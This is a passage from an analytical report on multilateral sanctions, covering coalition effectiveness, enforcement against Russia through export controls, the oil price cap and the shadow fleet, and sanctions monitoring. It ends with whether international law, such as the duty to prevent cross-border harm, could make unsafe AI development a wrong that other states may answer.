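According to The New York Times, the TIES data suggest that the success rate is higher when threats are counted as well as imposed sanctions. T. Clifton Morgan, one of the political scientists who built the database, told the newspaper that carrying out a threat can make later threats more credible, even if the sanctions achieve nothing. No database can record the governments that dropped a plan because they expected sanctions nobody had yet threatened.

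Because of this bias, the 34 per cent success rate for imposed sanctions does not measure the chance that a policy of threatening sanctions will work. The true success rate is not necessarily high, though. A successful threat may have concerned something the target cared little about, and a government that gives in may have been planning to change course anyway. Senders also have reasons to keep failed threats quiet.

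### Does a larger coalition help?

Several studies based on the Hufbauer data found that sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded no more often than those imposed by one state, and some found that they succeeded less often. A large coalition does have two advantages over a single state. If one country stops selling a product, the target can usually buy it from another, but that becomes harder as more suppliers join. The target also finds it harder to dismiss the demands of many governments as one rival's hostility.

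Lisa Martin's 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation* examines how a state that wants sanctions persuades others to join. Potential partners worry that the leading state will abandon the sanctions first, or let its own companies take over the business its partners give up. Martin found that they cooperate more when the leading state visibly accepts losses itself, which makes its commitment credible, and when an international institution has called for the sanctions.

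One of Martin's cases is the European Community's ban on Argentine imports after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Ireland and Italy dropped out in May, but the other members kept the ban. Martin argues that the Community made this possible because members could offer support for sanctions in return for concessions in their budget dispute with Britain. A group of states with no other shared business would have had less to bargain with.

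Martin wanted to explain cooperation. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, examined whether sanctions work, using 110 of the Hufbauer cases. He graded cooperation on a four-point scale and noted whether an international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions. Large coalitions were rare. The main sender had no help in 61 cases and significant cooperation in only 10.

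Drezner found that coalitions without an organisation's support won fewer concessions than states acting alone, and that cooperation was more useful when an organisation supported it. How much more useful depends on the breadth of the coalition. His model scores each arrangement, with higher scores for larger expected concessions. If other conditions are the same, a lone sender scores about −0.6, a broad coalition without an organisation −2.4, and an equally broad coalition with one −0.1. A coalition with an organisation but only minor cooperation scores −0.8, slightly worse than a lone sender.

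These scores are uncertain because they come from few cases. They also hold the economic damage to the target constant, which understates the benefit of a larger coalition. Sanctions cost the target about 1 per cent of its national income when one state acted alone and 3.6 per cent when cooperation was significant, and Drezner found that higher costs brought larger concessions. Allowing for this difference in cost narrows, but does not close, the gap between lone senders and broad coalitions without an organisation.

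Drezner tested three explanations for the weakness of such coalitions. The first was that senders look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes. The second was that members unite around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then cannot compromise. He found little support for either. The third was poor enforcement, through smuggling or backsliding. Smuggling did not seem to be the cause, since larger coalitions did impose higher costs. That left backsliding, in which governments join at first and later resume trade, so a target that expects this can wait for it to happen.

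His main example is President Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, imposed in January 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of the embargo. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina abandoned its promise. Australia and Canada increased their sales as well. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

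Drezner thinks organisations help more by reassuring members who stay than by punishing those who leave. Regular meetings let each government see that the others are still taking part. A government can also tell its exporters that it has a duty to the organisation. An organisation can compensate the members that lose the most trade, as happened for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s.

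CoCom fits this account fairly well, since its weekly meetings continued for more than four decades without a treaty. The League is a harder case because it kept most of its members together for eight months but had no influence over American oil companies. Even an organisation that can keep members from leaving a coalition cannot make up for a supplier that never joined.

Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with the TIES data and found, contrary to the earlier result, that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. They also found that the difference depended on how many issues were in dispute and on whether an institution was involved.

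One explanation starts from what coalition members want. If they have a single demand, such as the release of a prisoner, they can agree on when the target has met it. If some members care most about a weapons programme and others about trade or human rights, the target can split the coalition by offering a deal that satisfies only some of them. An institution helps by setting the demands in advance.

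The two studies therefore agree that institutions matter but disagree about coalitions that act without an institution. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. The Hufbauer list concentrates on serious political disputes from 1914 onwards, whereas the version of TIES that Bapat and Morgan used covers 1971 to 2000 and includes threats and many ordinary trade disputes. The methods also differed. Drezner measured how much the target conceded and graded the degree of cooperation, while Bapat and Morgan measured how often sanctions succeeded and compared those with one sender to those with several.

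The results also depend on the period. The table in Cato Unbound gives totals for all American sanctions and for those the United States imposed alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for sanctions it imposed with partners.

| Period | United States alone | United States with partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 successes in 19 cases (53%) | 7 in 17 (41%) |
| 1970–2014 | 11 in 54 (20%) | 25 in 57 (44%) |

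Before 1970, US sanctions succeeded slightly more often when the United States acted alone than when it had partners, though there were few cases. Since then they have succeeded more than twice as often with partners, because the success rate of sanctions it imposes alone has fallen sharply. One likely reason is that many early targets depended on American money. In 1956 Britain abandoned its invasion of Egypt after Washington refused to support the pound. As other economies grew, targets found it easier to replace American trade and aid.

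These simple counts do not allow for differences between cases. Partners may join when they expect sanctions to work, which would make coalitions look more effective than they are. Still, the change helps explain why studies weighted towards earlier decades found so little benefit from cooperation. Partners are probably an advantage for a sender today, provided they stick to a common demand and have a standing body to keep them cooperating.

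### Three different aims

Combining both periods in the Cato Unbound table shows how success rates differ by aim, for sanctions by single states and coalitions together.

| Aim | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 | 46 | 50% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 29 | 90 | 32% |
| Weakening the target's armed forces | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 36 | 28% |
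| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Sanctions stopped a military adventure four times, all before 1970, and the ten attempts since then failed. Governments give up a minor policy more readily than a war they have already started. A coalition that wants to change a policy therefore has its best chance if it asks for something limited and acts before the target has committed itself.

Denying a capability is a different task because it does not require the target's agreement. Success is measured by how long the target goes without the technology, or how much more it pays for a worse version, so a yes-or-no score is a poor fit. CoCom could have delayed Soviet computers by several years without winning any concessions. Such a delay is valuable only if the sanctioning states use the time.

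Denial depends more on which states join than on how many. Canada alone could threaten Italy's supply of nickel, while fifty League members could not threaten its supply of oil. States that make none of the restricted goods may still be useful members if the target would otherwise buy through them, but each one adds a border for the coalition to watch. The Western coalition that has restricted exports to Russia since 2022 has faced this problem with goods passing through third countries.

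The size of a coalition matters most when sanctions are meant to signal disapproval or to warn other governments. Drezner notes that some scholars treat broad support as a success in itself, whatever the target does. That standard is too low, because a coalition can meet it merely by forming. A better test is whether the intended audience changed its behaviour, though this is hard to observe. For example, Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, while the League was still debating an oil embargo on Italy, but Hitler had other reasons to think that Britain and France would not fight.

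A coalition that demanded an end to a national AI programme would be seeking a major policy change, which past sanctions have achieved in fewer than a third of cases. It could instead try to delay the programme by withholding equipment. This would not require the target government to concede anything, but it could work only if the main suppliers joined and kept their controls in place for as long as the delay was needed.

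## How is an embargo enforced without the Security Council?

The Security Council has no customs officers or police, so national export offices, customs services, banks and courts enforce every embargo, whether or not the Council ordered it. A coalition can count only on its own members' institutions. The coalition that has sanctioned Russia since 2022 began from a strong position. In 2021 its members bought nearly 55 per cent of Russia's exports and supplied about half of its imports, mostly advanced goods, according to *A game of cat and mouse*, a study by the Polish research centre OSW.

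### One shipment of chips

Suppose a Russian missile factory needs 10,000 signal-processing chips. An American company designed them, a factory in Malaysia made them, and a distributor in Germany has them in stock. The order comes from a trading company in Hong Kong that is three months old.

The coalition must first agree to include such chips in the embargo. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan share a list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list has six tiers, the first of which consists of integrated circuits (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*). No joint body can impose the list, so each government adopts it separately.

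In the EU, all 27 governments must approve new sanctions, and some use that power to bargain. Hungary and Slovakia held up a package in 2026 until Russian oil reached them again through the Druzhba pipeline, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions tracker*. That July, Greece delayed the next package until the others let its shipping companies keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas. The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026) adds that Bulgaria kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the sanctions list, and that Portugal and France blocked a ban on Russian cod and pollock.

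The agreed measures then need a basis in national law. EU regulations bind companies throughout the EU directly, but each member state prosecutes violations itself. A 2024 directive narrowed the differences between member states. For the most serious offences, each state's maximum fine for companies must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €40 million. In the United States, anyone who wilfully breaks export controls faces up to 20 years in prison.

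Members' lists of sanctioned ships also differ. By the end of July 2026, Canada had sanctioned 731 ships linked to Russia, the EU 672, Britain 620 and the United States 242, according to *Sanctions restrictions in the energy sector* (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026). An American company may therefore be free to deal with a tanker that a Canadian company must avoid.

The German distributor would need a licence to sell the chips to Russia, and the German authorities would refuse it. The distributor could sell many ordinary chips to Hong Kong without a licence, but the most sensitive ones need a licence for almost any destination outside the EU. Since 2024, EU exporters of the most sensitive goods have also had to include a contract clause forbidding resale to Russia, but a buyer can sign the contract and ignore the clause.

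German customs officers would see an apparently lawful export to Hong Kong, one of the world's main electronics trading centres. An earlier *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) explains that coalition countries send so many of these goods to Hong Kong that nobody can realistically separate normal trade from goods bound for Russia. The seller, its bank and the freight company therefore do much of the checking.

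*Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026) lists warning signs that a buyer may be evading sanctions. The buyer may be newly registered, offer too much money, or name a freight company as the final recipient. It may also claim to be a manufacturer in Hong Kong, which has very little manufacturing, or change the payment details at the last minute. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024) argues for relying more on banks. Unlike a customs officer, a bank can sometimes see that the money for a Hong Kong order came from Russia.

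The first evidence that chips have evaded an embargo may be a serial number in the wreckage of a missile. Ukrainian military intelligence has catalogued about 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons, about 68 per cent of them from American companies. Investigators can trace a chip from its manufacturer to a German distributor and then to Hong Kong. They often can't trace it further, because Hong Kong's government enforces UN sanctions but not those of other states.

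Penalties for those caught vary widely. Shkurenko's examples include an Estonian freight company that paid €100,000 for helping to send testing machines to Russia through Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and two people in Finland who received suspended sentences for exporting drones and processors worth €140,000. In 2026 German police made arrests over 16,000 deliveries, worth €30 million, to 24 Russian defence companies.

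Governments also spend different amounts on enforcement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls around the world, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024. In 2023 Britain promised £50 million over two years for a programme that included sanctions enforcement. The EU has no central enforcement agency. Goods can leave its customs union through any member's ports, so a smuggler can choose the country with the weakest checks.

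### Reaching companies outside the coalition

The Hong Kong company could bypass Germany and buy the chips straight from Malaysia, which has not joined the sanctions. The United States tries to prevent this with its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. A company that ships such a chip to Russia without an American licence breaks American law even if neither the chip nor the company has ever been in the United States. American controls on AI chips use the same method.

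The rule also gave governments a reason to join the coalition. In February 2022 the United States exempted countries that adopted similar controls. It initially left out South Korea, which obtained the exemption in early March after tightening its controls.

Secondary sanctions penalise people or firms in third countries for dealing with the target. In December 2023 President Biden authorised them against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. A bank that loses access to the American financial system can no longer make most dollar payments, and few international banks could survive that.

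India shows how strong the threat can be. During 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of one tier of listed electronics from India. By August 2024 monthly purchases had risen to $137 million. An American official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and in September purchases fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat. The timing supports this explanation, but the threat has worked less well on China, which remains Russia's main supplier.

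The EU long objected to American secondary sanctions but now puts similar pressure on third countries. In April 2026 it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan, the first use of a power it created in 2023 (Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia*). It also barred EU companies from dealing with four banks in Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Laos. It took five other foreign banks off the list after they promised to comply (Arendt's *EU adopts 20th package of restrictive measures against Russia*). In July the EU gave six months' notice of a ban on dealings with a Georgian refinery that processes Russian crude.

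Lawyers disagree about whether secondary sanctions are lawful. The American scholar Joshua Andresen argues that access to a country's market is a privilege, so a state may withhold it from foreigners who trade with its adversaries. Joy Gordon, in a chapter of Douhan's *Sanctions, Business and Human Rights* (2025), replies that the size of the American economy and the role of the dollar leave foreign companies no real choice. In 2018, for example, the Japanese company Panasonic suspended purchases from a Canadian supplier that mined cobalt in Cuba, because the cobalt could end up in batteries for cars sold in the United States.

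Andresen's argument is strongest when a state only tells its own companies whom not to deal with, as the EU does with foreign banks. This is close to the freedom to stop trading, which the International Court of Justice recognised in the Nicaragua case, though trade treaties may still limit that freedom. The argument is weaker when the United States fines or prosecutes a foreign company for something it did abroad, because the US is applying its own law in another state's territory.

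### Blocking statutes and cautious banks

Some governments have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to obey another state's sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws it lists and bars EU courts from enforcing judgments based on them. A company that loses money because of those laws may sue whoever caused the loss. China issued similar rules in 2021.

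The EU's statute has had little effect. In 2018 President Trump restored American sanctions on Iran, and the EU extended its statute to cover them. Total, Siemens and other large European companies withdrew from Iran anyway. A European court would have had to find that a company left because of American sanctions, and the company could say that Iran was no longer profitable. Any European fine would also have been small compared with losing the American market.

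The European Court of Justice made such excuses somewhat harder to sustain in 2021. Deutsche Telekom had cut off services to the German branch of an Iranian bank. The Court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must show another motive. The Court also told judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would cause the company disproportionate losses.

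Banks often refuse even business that sanctions allow, because the profit on one payment is small and the penalty for a mistake can be enormous. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Gordon adds that vague rules and unpredictable enforcement make it safer for a bank to avoid a sanctioned country altogether.

This caution can continue after a government relaxes its sanctions. In autumn 2026 the United States temporarily allowed some trade in Russian diesel, including imports. A tanker carrying about 40,000 tonnes from the Russian port of Primorsk waited off the American east coast in November and then turned away. The Slovenian report *Tanker z ruskim dizlom obrnil*, from 24ur, explains that New Jersey's governor had warned ports that a separate legal ban still applied, and that banks were expected to avoid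 financing such deals. A coalition that offers to lift sanctions in return for concessions may therefore be unable to restore trade quickly.

### What neutral states may do

States outside a coalition have no general duty to join its embargo. Lim and Mitchell reach this conclusion in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, even though they think coalitions may take countermeasures against aggression. They draw on the law of neutrality, which states codified in two Hague conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not give weapons to either side in a war, but it may keep trading with both, and neither side may force it into the war.

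All states must cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression, but it is unsettled whether this duty requires them to join sanctions or only to refrain from helping the aggressor. Lim and Mitchell prefer the narrower reading. State practice supports it, since most states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine without imposing sanctions on Russia.

The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought that neutral states could continue their "customary trade" with a country at war. India's purchases of Russian oil fit this description poorly, because Russia supplied about 2 per cent of India's crude imports before it invaded Ukraine and 54 per cent in July 2026. But India bought the oil because it was cheap, not to harm Ukraine, and the Hague conventions do not require neutral states to keep their trade at its earlier level.

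The right to stay neutral also does not entitle a state to sell to the coalition. India may buy Russian oil, and the United States may respond with measures that break no obligation to India. A coalition can therefore put considerable pressure on neutral states while accepting their right to stay out. Neutrality offers less protection in a dispute without a war, because the Hague rules do not apply directly.

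### How much reached Russia

Direct exports of the listed battlefield goods from coalition countries to Russia have almost stopped. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Russia's total imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for long periods, even though its weapons factories needed more of them than before. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent.

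Earlier research by FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, found a smaller fall. It put Russia's imports of high-priority goods in 2023 at $12.5 billion, only 2 per cent below the pre-war level. Much of the difference may come from the data. Until 2023 researchers could use detailed Russian customs records, but these are now incomplete, so the newer study relies on what other countries report selling. Those countries have reasons to hide sales, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no usable figures, so the real fall is probably smaller than the newer study suggests.

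Shkurenko divides the imports that still reach Russia into three main channels. About 67 per cent come from producers outside the coalition, up from 55 per cent in 2023. About 16 per cent are goods made in coalition countries and resold by intermediaries, down from 21 per cent. About 13 per cent are goods that coalition companies make in factories elsewhere, down from 18 per cent.

Russia also pays more for these goods. In 2025 it paid China about 300 per cent more than China's other customers did, while its premium over the world market price, across all suppliers, was below 50 per cent for most of the war. Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks. If Chinese goods are normally cheap, even a large markup may leave them close to the world price. The figures also depend on how the premium is calculated, and some of it may reflect better products rather than sanctions.

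Computer-controlled machine tools are the exception to the fall in quantities. Russia used to buy most of them from coalition countries, but it has switched to Chinese machines and now imports more than before the war, again at about four times the price other buyers pay China.

### An example of leakage

Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year at $100 each, 80,000 of them from a coalition and 20,000 from outsiders. The coalition then stops selling. For every $100 that the price rises, the country would buy 20,000 fewer chips and outsiders would supply 20,000 more.

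Some traders also buy coalition chips and resell them secretly. They do this only when the price is above $200, because they must cover the cost of false papers and the risk of prosecution. For each further $100, they resell another 40,000 chips.

At the new price, the country wants to buy exactly as many chips as it can get. If *p* is the price in hundreds of dollars and quantities are in thousands, demand is 120 − 20*p*, outsiders supply 20*p*, and resellers supply 40(*p* − 2). Setting demand equal to total supply gives *p* = 2.5, or $250. The table compares this result with simpler cases.

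| Case | Chips obtained | Price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the embargo | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| Outsiders cannot expand and nobody resells | 20,000 | $500 | $10 million |
| Outsiders expand | 60,000 | $300 | $18 million |
| Outsiders expand and traders resell | 70,000 | $250 | $17.5 million |

The coalition has withdrawn 80 per cent of the supply, but the country loses only 30 per cent of its chips because outsiders now provide 50,000 and resellers 20,000. Resold coalition goods make up 29 per cent of the chips it still receives, the same as the combined share of the two coalition channels in Shkurenko's figures for Russia.

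Stopping all resale would remove 20,000 chips, but the price would rise to $300 and outside producers would replace half of them, so the total would fall by only 10,000. To reduce it further, the coalition would have to persuade the outside producers to join, which is difficult because their income from these sales has risen from $2 million to $12.5 million.

The example leaves out time and quality. Outsiders may need years to build factories, so in the first year the target might be closer to the second row. Outsiders' chips may also be worse. But the example also assumes that outsiders can sell more to the target only by producing more. If outsiders' other customers switched to coalition suppliers, outsiders could sell their existing output to the target, and the embargo would be even weaker.

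### The oil price cap

The coalition wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without removing Russian oil from the market. Fakti's *Europe is holding a scapegoat against Moscow's shadowy fleet* summarises an essay in which the economists Robin Brooks and Ben Harris recall fears that a full embargo could push the price of crude from about $75 a barrel to $200. At that price, Russia might have earned more from oil even if it sold less.

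In December 2022 the G7, the EU and Australia set a price cap of $60 a barrel. Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude bound for other countries only if the buyer paid no more than that. The cap seemed enforceable because Western companies owned about 70 per cent of the ships carrying Russian oil and insured nearly 90 per cent of them.

Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025) called the $60 cap on Russian oil "largely ineffective". The EU lowered it to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026, using a formula that sets it 15 per cent below the recent average market price (Zaikova, in *New Greek tankers join Russia's shadow fleet for the first time*). Britain and Canada followed the first cut, but the United States did not. In 2026 war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices. The formula would then have raised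 the cap, but in July the EU froze it at $44.10 for a year.

Russia's main export crude sold for about $57 a barrel that month, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026). Yet tankers insured by the International Group, the mostly Western clubs that cover much of the world's shipping, carried 32 per cent of Russia's crude. Some cargoes may have sold for less than the average or been exempt, but the gap suggests that many declared prices were false or that checks were weak.

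Russia has avoided the cap mainly with its "shadow fleet", tankers with no Western owner, manager or insurer. A January 2026 report by 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster, cites an estimate of about 940 such ships, or 17 per cent of the world's oil tankers. Dodonov and colleagues counted only those that left Russian ports loaded or transferred oil at sea in July 2026. They found 154, of which 93 per cent were more than 15 years old.

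Sanctioned tankers carry less oil, but many stay in business. A tanker carries about 30 per cent less oil in the six months after the EU sanctions it, and about 70 per cent less after the United States does, according to figures from *The Economist* reported by 24 Kanal. American sanctions probably have a larger effect because ports and banks fear secondary sanctions. Tankers under EU sanctions still carried 48 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports in June 2026, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv that favours stronger sanctions.

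The EU has also prepared a complete ban on shipping and insuring Russian oil, to be introduced with the G7. Harris, in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed*, objects that the ban would push the remaining trade into the shadow fleet and leave the coalition unable to enforce a price cap. He would instead pressure the countries that register badly insured ships. His objection is sound as long as Russia can buy more old tankers, but the cap has not worked well even with Western ships carrying some of the oil.

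### Boarding tankers at sea

A sanctions listing does not entitle a navy to board a foreign ship. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, but a warship may check a ship that seems to have no nationality. European governments have therefore asked flag states to remove shadow tankers from their registers. In October 2026, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that African countries had removed hundreds of ships at the EU's request and that Europeans had boarded ships six times in recent months (24 Kanal).

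*Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from PISM, another Polish research institute, counts more than a dozen tankers detained in EU waters during 2025 and 2026, few compared with the 154 that carried oil in a single month. Boardings can still raise costs for the other tankers through delays and the fear of losing a ship. Since July 2026, EU states have also been able to sell oil from detained tankers.

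Russia has responded by registering more tankers itself. In July 2026, 30 per cent of the crude carried by the shadow fleet travelled under the Russian flag, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. A European navy can't treat these ships as stateless, and boarding one could lead to a clash with Russia. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that some tankers have crossed the English Channel with a military escort.

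### What the sanctions on Russia achieved

Tighter oil sanctions seemed to be working in late 2025. Russia's oil export revenue fell to $11 billion in November, the lowest monthly figure since the invasion of Ukraine (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, *Russian Oil Tracker*, 2025), and to about $9.5 billion in February 2026. Revenue rose to $15.8 billion in June after the war with Iran raised oil prices, then fell to $13.8 billion in July, partly because Ukrainian drones had damaged Russian refineries.

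Dodonov and colleagues expect Russia to earn $182 billion from oil exports in 2026, compared with $158 billion in 2025. They forecast $176 billion if the coalition increases the pressure and $196 billion if it enforces its sanctions weakly. Stricter enforcement could therefore cost Russia about $20 billion a year, but even $176 billion is more than it earned in 2025, because the price of oil has affected its earnings more than the sanctions have.

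The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) cites a sharply slowing Russian economy and a sovereign wealth fund that has used up more than two-thirds of its liquid assets. Sanctions probably contributed to both, but so did the cost of the war. After more than four years, sanctions have made Russia's weapons more expensive, left it dependent on China and reduced its oil profits, but they have not made it withdraw from Ukraine or stopped it from producing missiles.

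### Monitoring without a UN panel

Coalitions also need evidence about who is breaking an embargo. The Security Council often appoints independent experts to collect it. From 2009 a UN panel, which included experts from Russia and China, investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel had been examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. The sanctions stayed in force.

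In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea. They are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that North Korea had sent Russia as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. In its second, that October, it estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

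The new team can publish its members' intelligence without needing agreement from Russia or China. But it has no UN mandate, so other governments have no duty to answer its questions. Its members are all rivals of North Korea, and states that distrust them can dismiss its reports more easily than the panel's. The team would be more persuasive if it published evidence that others could check, such as satellite images and shipping records.

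States disagree about whether there are any UN sanctions on Iran to monitor. The Security Council lifted most of its sanctions after the 2015 nuclear agreement but included a procedure, called snapback, to restore them. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back on its own.

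Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The three governments say the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The EU restored its own measures two days later. Russia, China and Iran say the European governments had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. They also say the Council's 2015 resolution expired on 18 October.

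The European case is the stronger one because the resolution required only that a party to the agreement notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious violation, and all three European states were still parties. The United States had tried the same in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and almost the whole Council rejected its claim.

If the Europeans are right, every UN member must apply the sanctions, whatever its other treaties say. If Russia and China are right, states need another legal basis to apply them, as with any other coalition sanctions. Russia and China have resisted reviving the UN committee and expert panel that used to oversee the sanctions. So even if the sanctions legally bind China, Western governments have to enforce them against Chinese buyers of Iranian oil by blacklisting ships and imposing secondary sanctions themselves.

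## Would unsafe AI development be a legal wrong that other states may answer?

A coalition that wants to justify sanctions over unsafe AI as countermeasures must identify a legal duty that the target state has broken. No treaty in force forbids states to train dangerous AI models or to let their companies do so. The coalition would probably rely on the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other states, which the International Court of Justice has applied to sea mines, river pollution and climate change. Governments disagree about whether this duty covers cyber operations, and no court has applied it to AI.

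### What treaties already cover

Some treaties that don't mention AI still restrict particular uses of it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its parties from developing biological weapons and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. A party that used an AI model to develop such a weapon would break the convention. But the ban concerns pathogens, toxins and the means of delivering them, so a government does not clearly break it by letting a company train a general-purpose model that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon.

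In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. Its parties commit to assessing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to national security work. It therefore barely covers the training runs that would worry a coalition most. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* lists it among AI agreements with limited scope, limited membership or no means of enforcement.

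Human rights treaties require governments to protect people from harm by companies, but mainly people under their own jurisdiction. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says only that this duty "arguably" extends beyond a state's borders.

A new treaty may be slow to arrive. The UN first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and talks on them recently suffered a setback (Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). Lee Jae-min, a South Korean law professor, warns that a global agreement on AI could take years (in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*). Koh and Walton argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether international law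 should govern AI at all.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, finding that Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

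Albania's control of the coast did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil, so the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, such as Albania's close watch on the channel. A state harmed by a foreign AI system would have the same difficulty, because it cannot inspect another country's laboratories.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The Court explained that reasonable care requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them against public and private operators. If an industrial project may cause significant environmental harm across a border, the state must also assess the effects beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising construction before it had properly notified Argentina. But Argentina had not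 shown that Uruguay was careless about pollution, and the completed mill stayed open.

A state can break the duty to assess without causing damage. In 2015 the Court ruled that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road it built along a river on its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

The International Law Commission set out these rules more fully in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility. They apply to activities that are otherwise lawful, and they count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, which fits many fears about AI. A state must require prior authorisation for such activities and base its decision on an assessment of the danger. If the assessment shows a risk to other states, the state must notify and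 consult them, but they cannot veto the activity. It may also withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, and AI training methods could qualify on both grounds.

The prevention articles cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. In the Commission's example of stockpiled weapons, an accidental explosion could be a consequence of storing them, because the materials are dangerous in themselves, but their use in war is not. A government could compare someone else's misuse of an AI model to the use of the weapons in war. An AI agent that damages a power station without instructions is more like the accidental explosion, but a critic could still object that training an AI model is not physically dangerous in itself.

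### How far the climate opinion reaches

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025), the International Court of Justice extended the duty of prevention to a danger that every state helps to create. It said the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm", a passage highlighted by the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. According to the University of Auckland, the Court also described the care states must take over the climate as "stringent".

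The International Court of Justice unanimously treated the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as an obligation *erga omnes*, owed to all states (Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*). An uninjured state may therefore demand that a breach stop. It cannot, however, claim reparation for itself (Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*). The Court did not decide whether such a state may take countermeasures.

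Supporters of sanctions over AI could argue that an engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond human control would threaten every country, as warming does, so the duty to prevent it should also be owed to all states. The analogy is reasonable, but it takes the law further than the Court did. The judges were interpreting duties to protect the environment and could draw on three decades of climate treaties and on scientific reports whose summaries governments approve line by line. AI has no comparable treaties, and the UN decided only in 2025 to create a scientific panel on it. The opinion is also not binding in itself, though it carries great authority.

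The Corfu Channel principle is a better starting point because it is not limited to the environment. Coco and Dias (*Handle with Care*, 2024) argue that international obligations apply to new technologies as they arise, so states must already take care over the design, development and use of AI. In their view, the duty applies no matter who causes the harm, and it arises when a state knows, or should know, that acts violating other states' rights are coming from its territory. They propose measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation. Just Security says more cautiously that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents on their territory.

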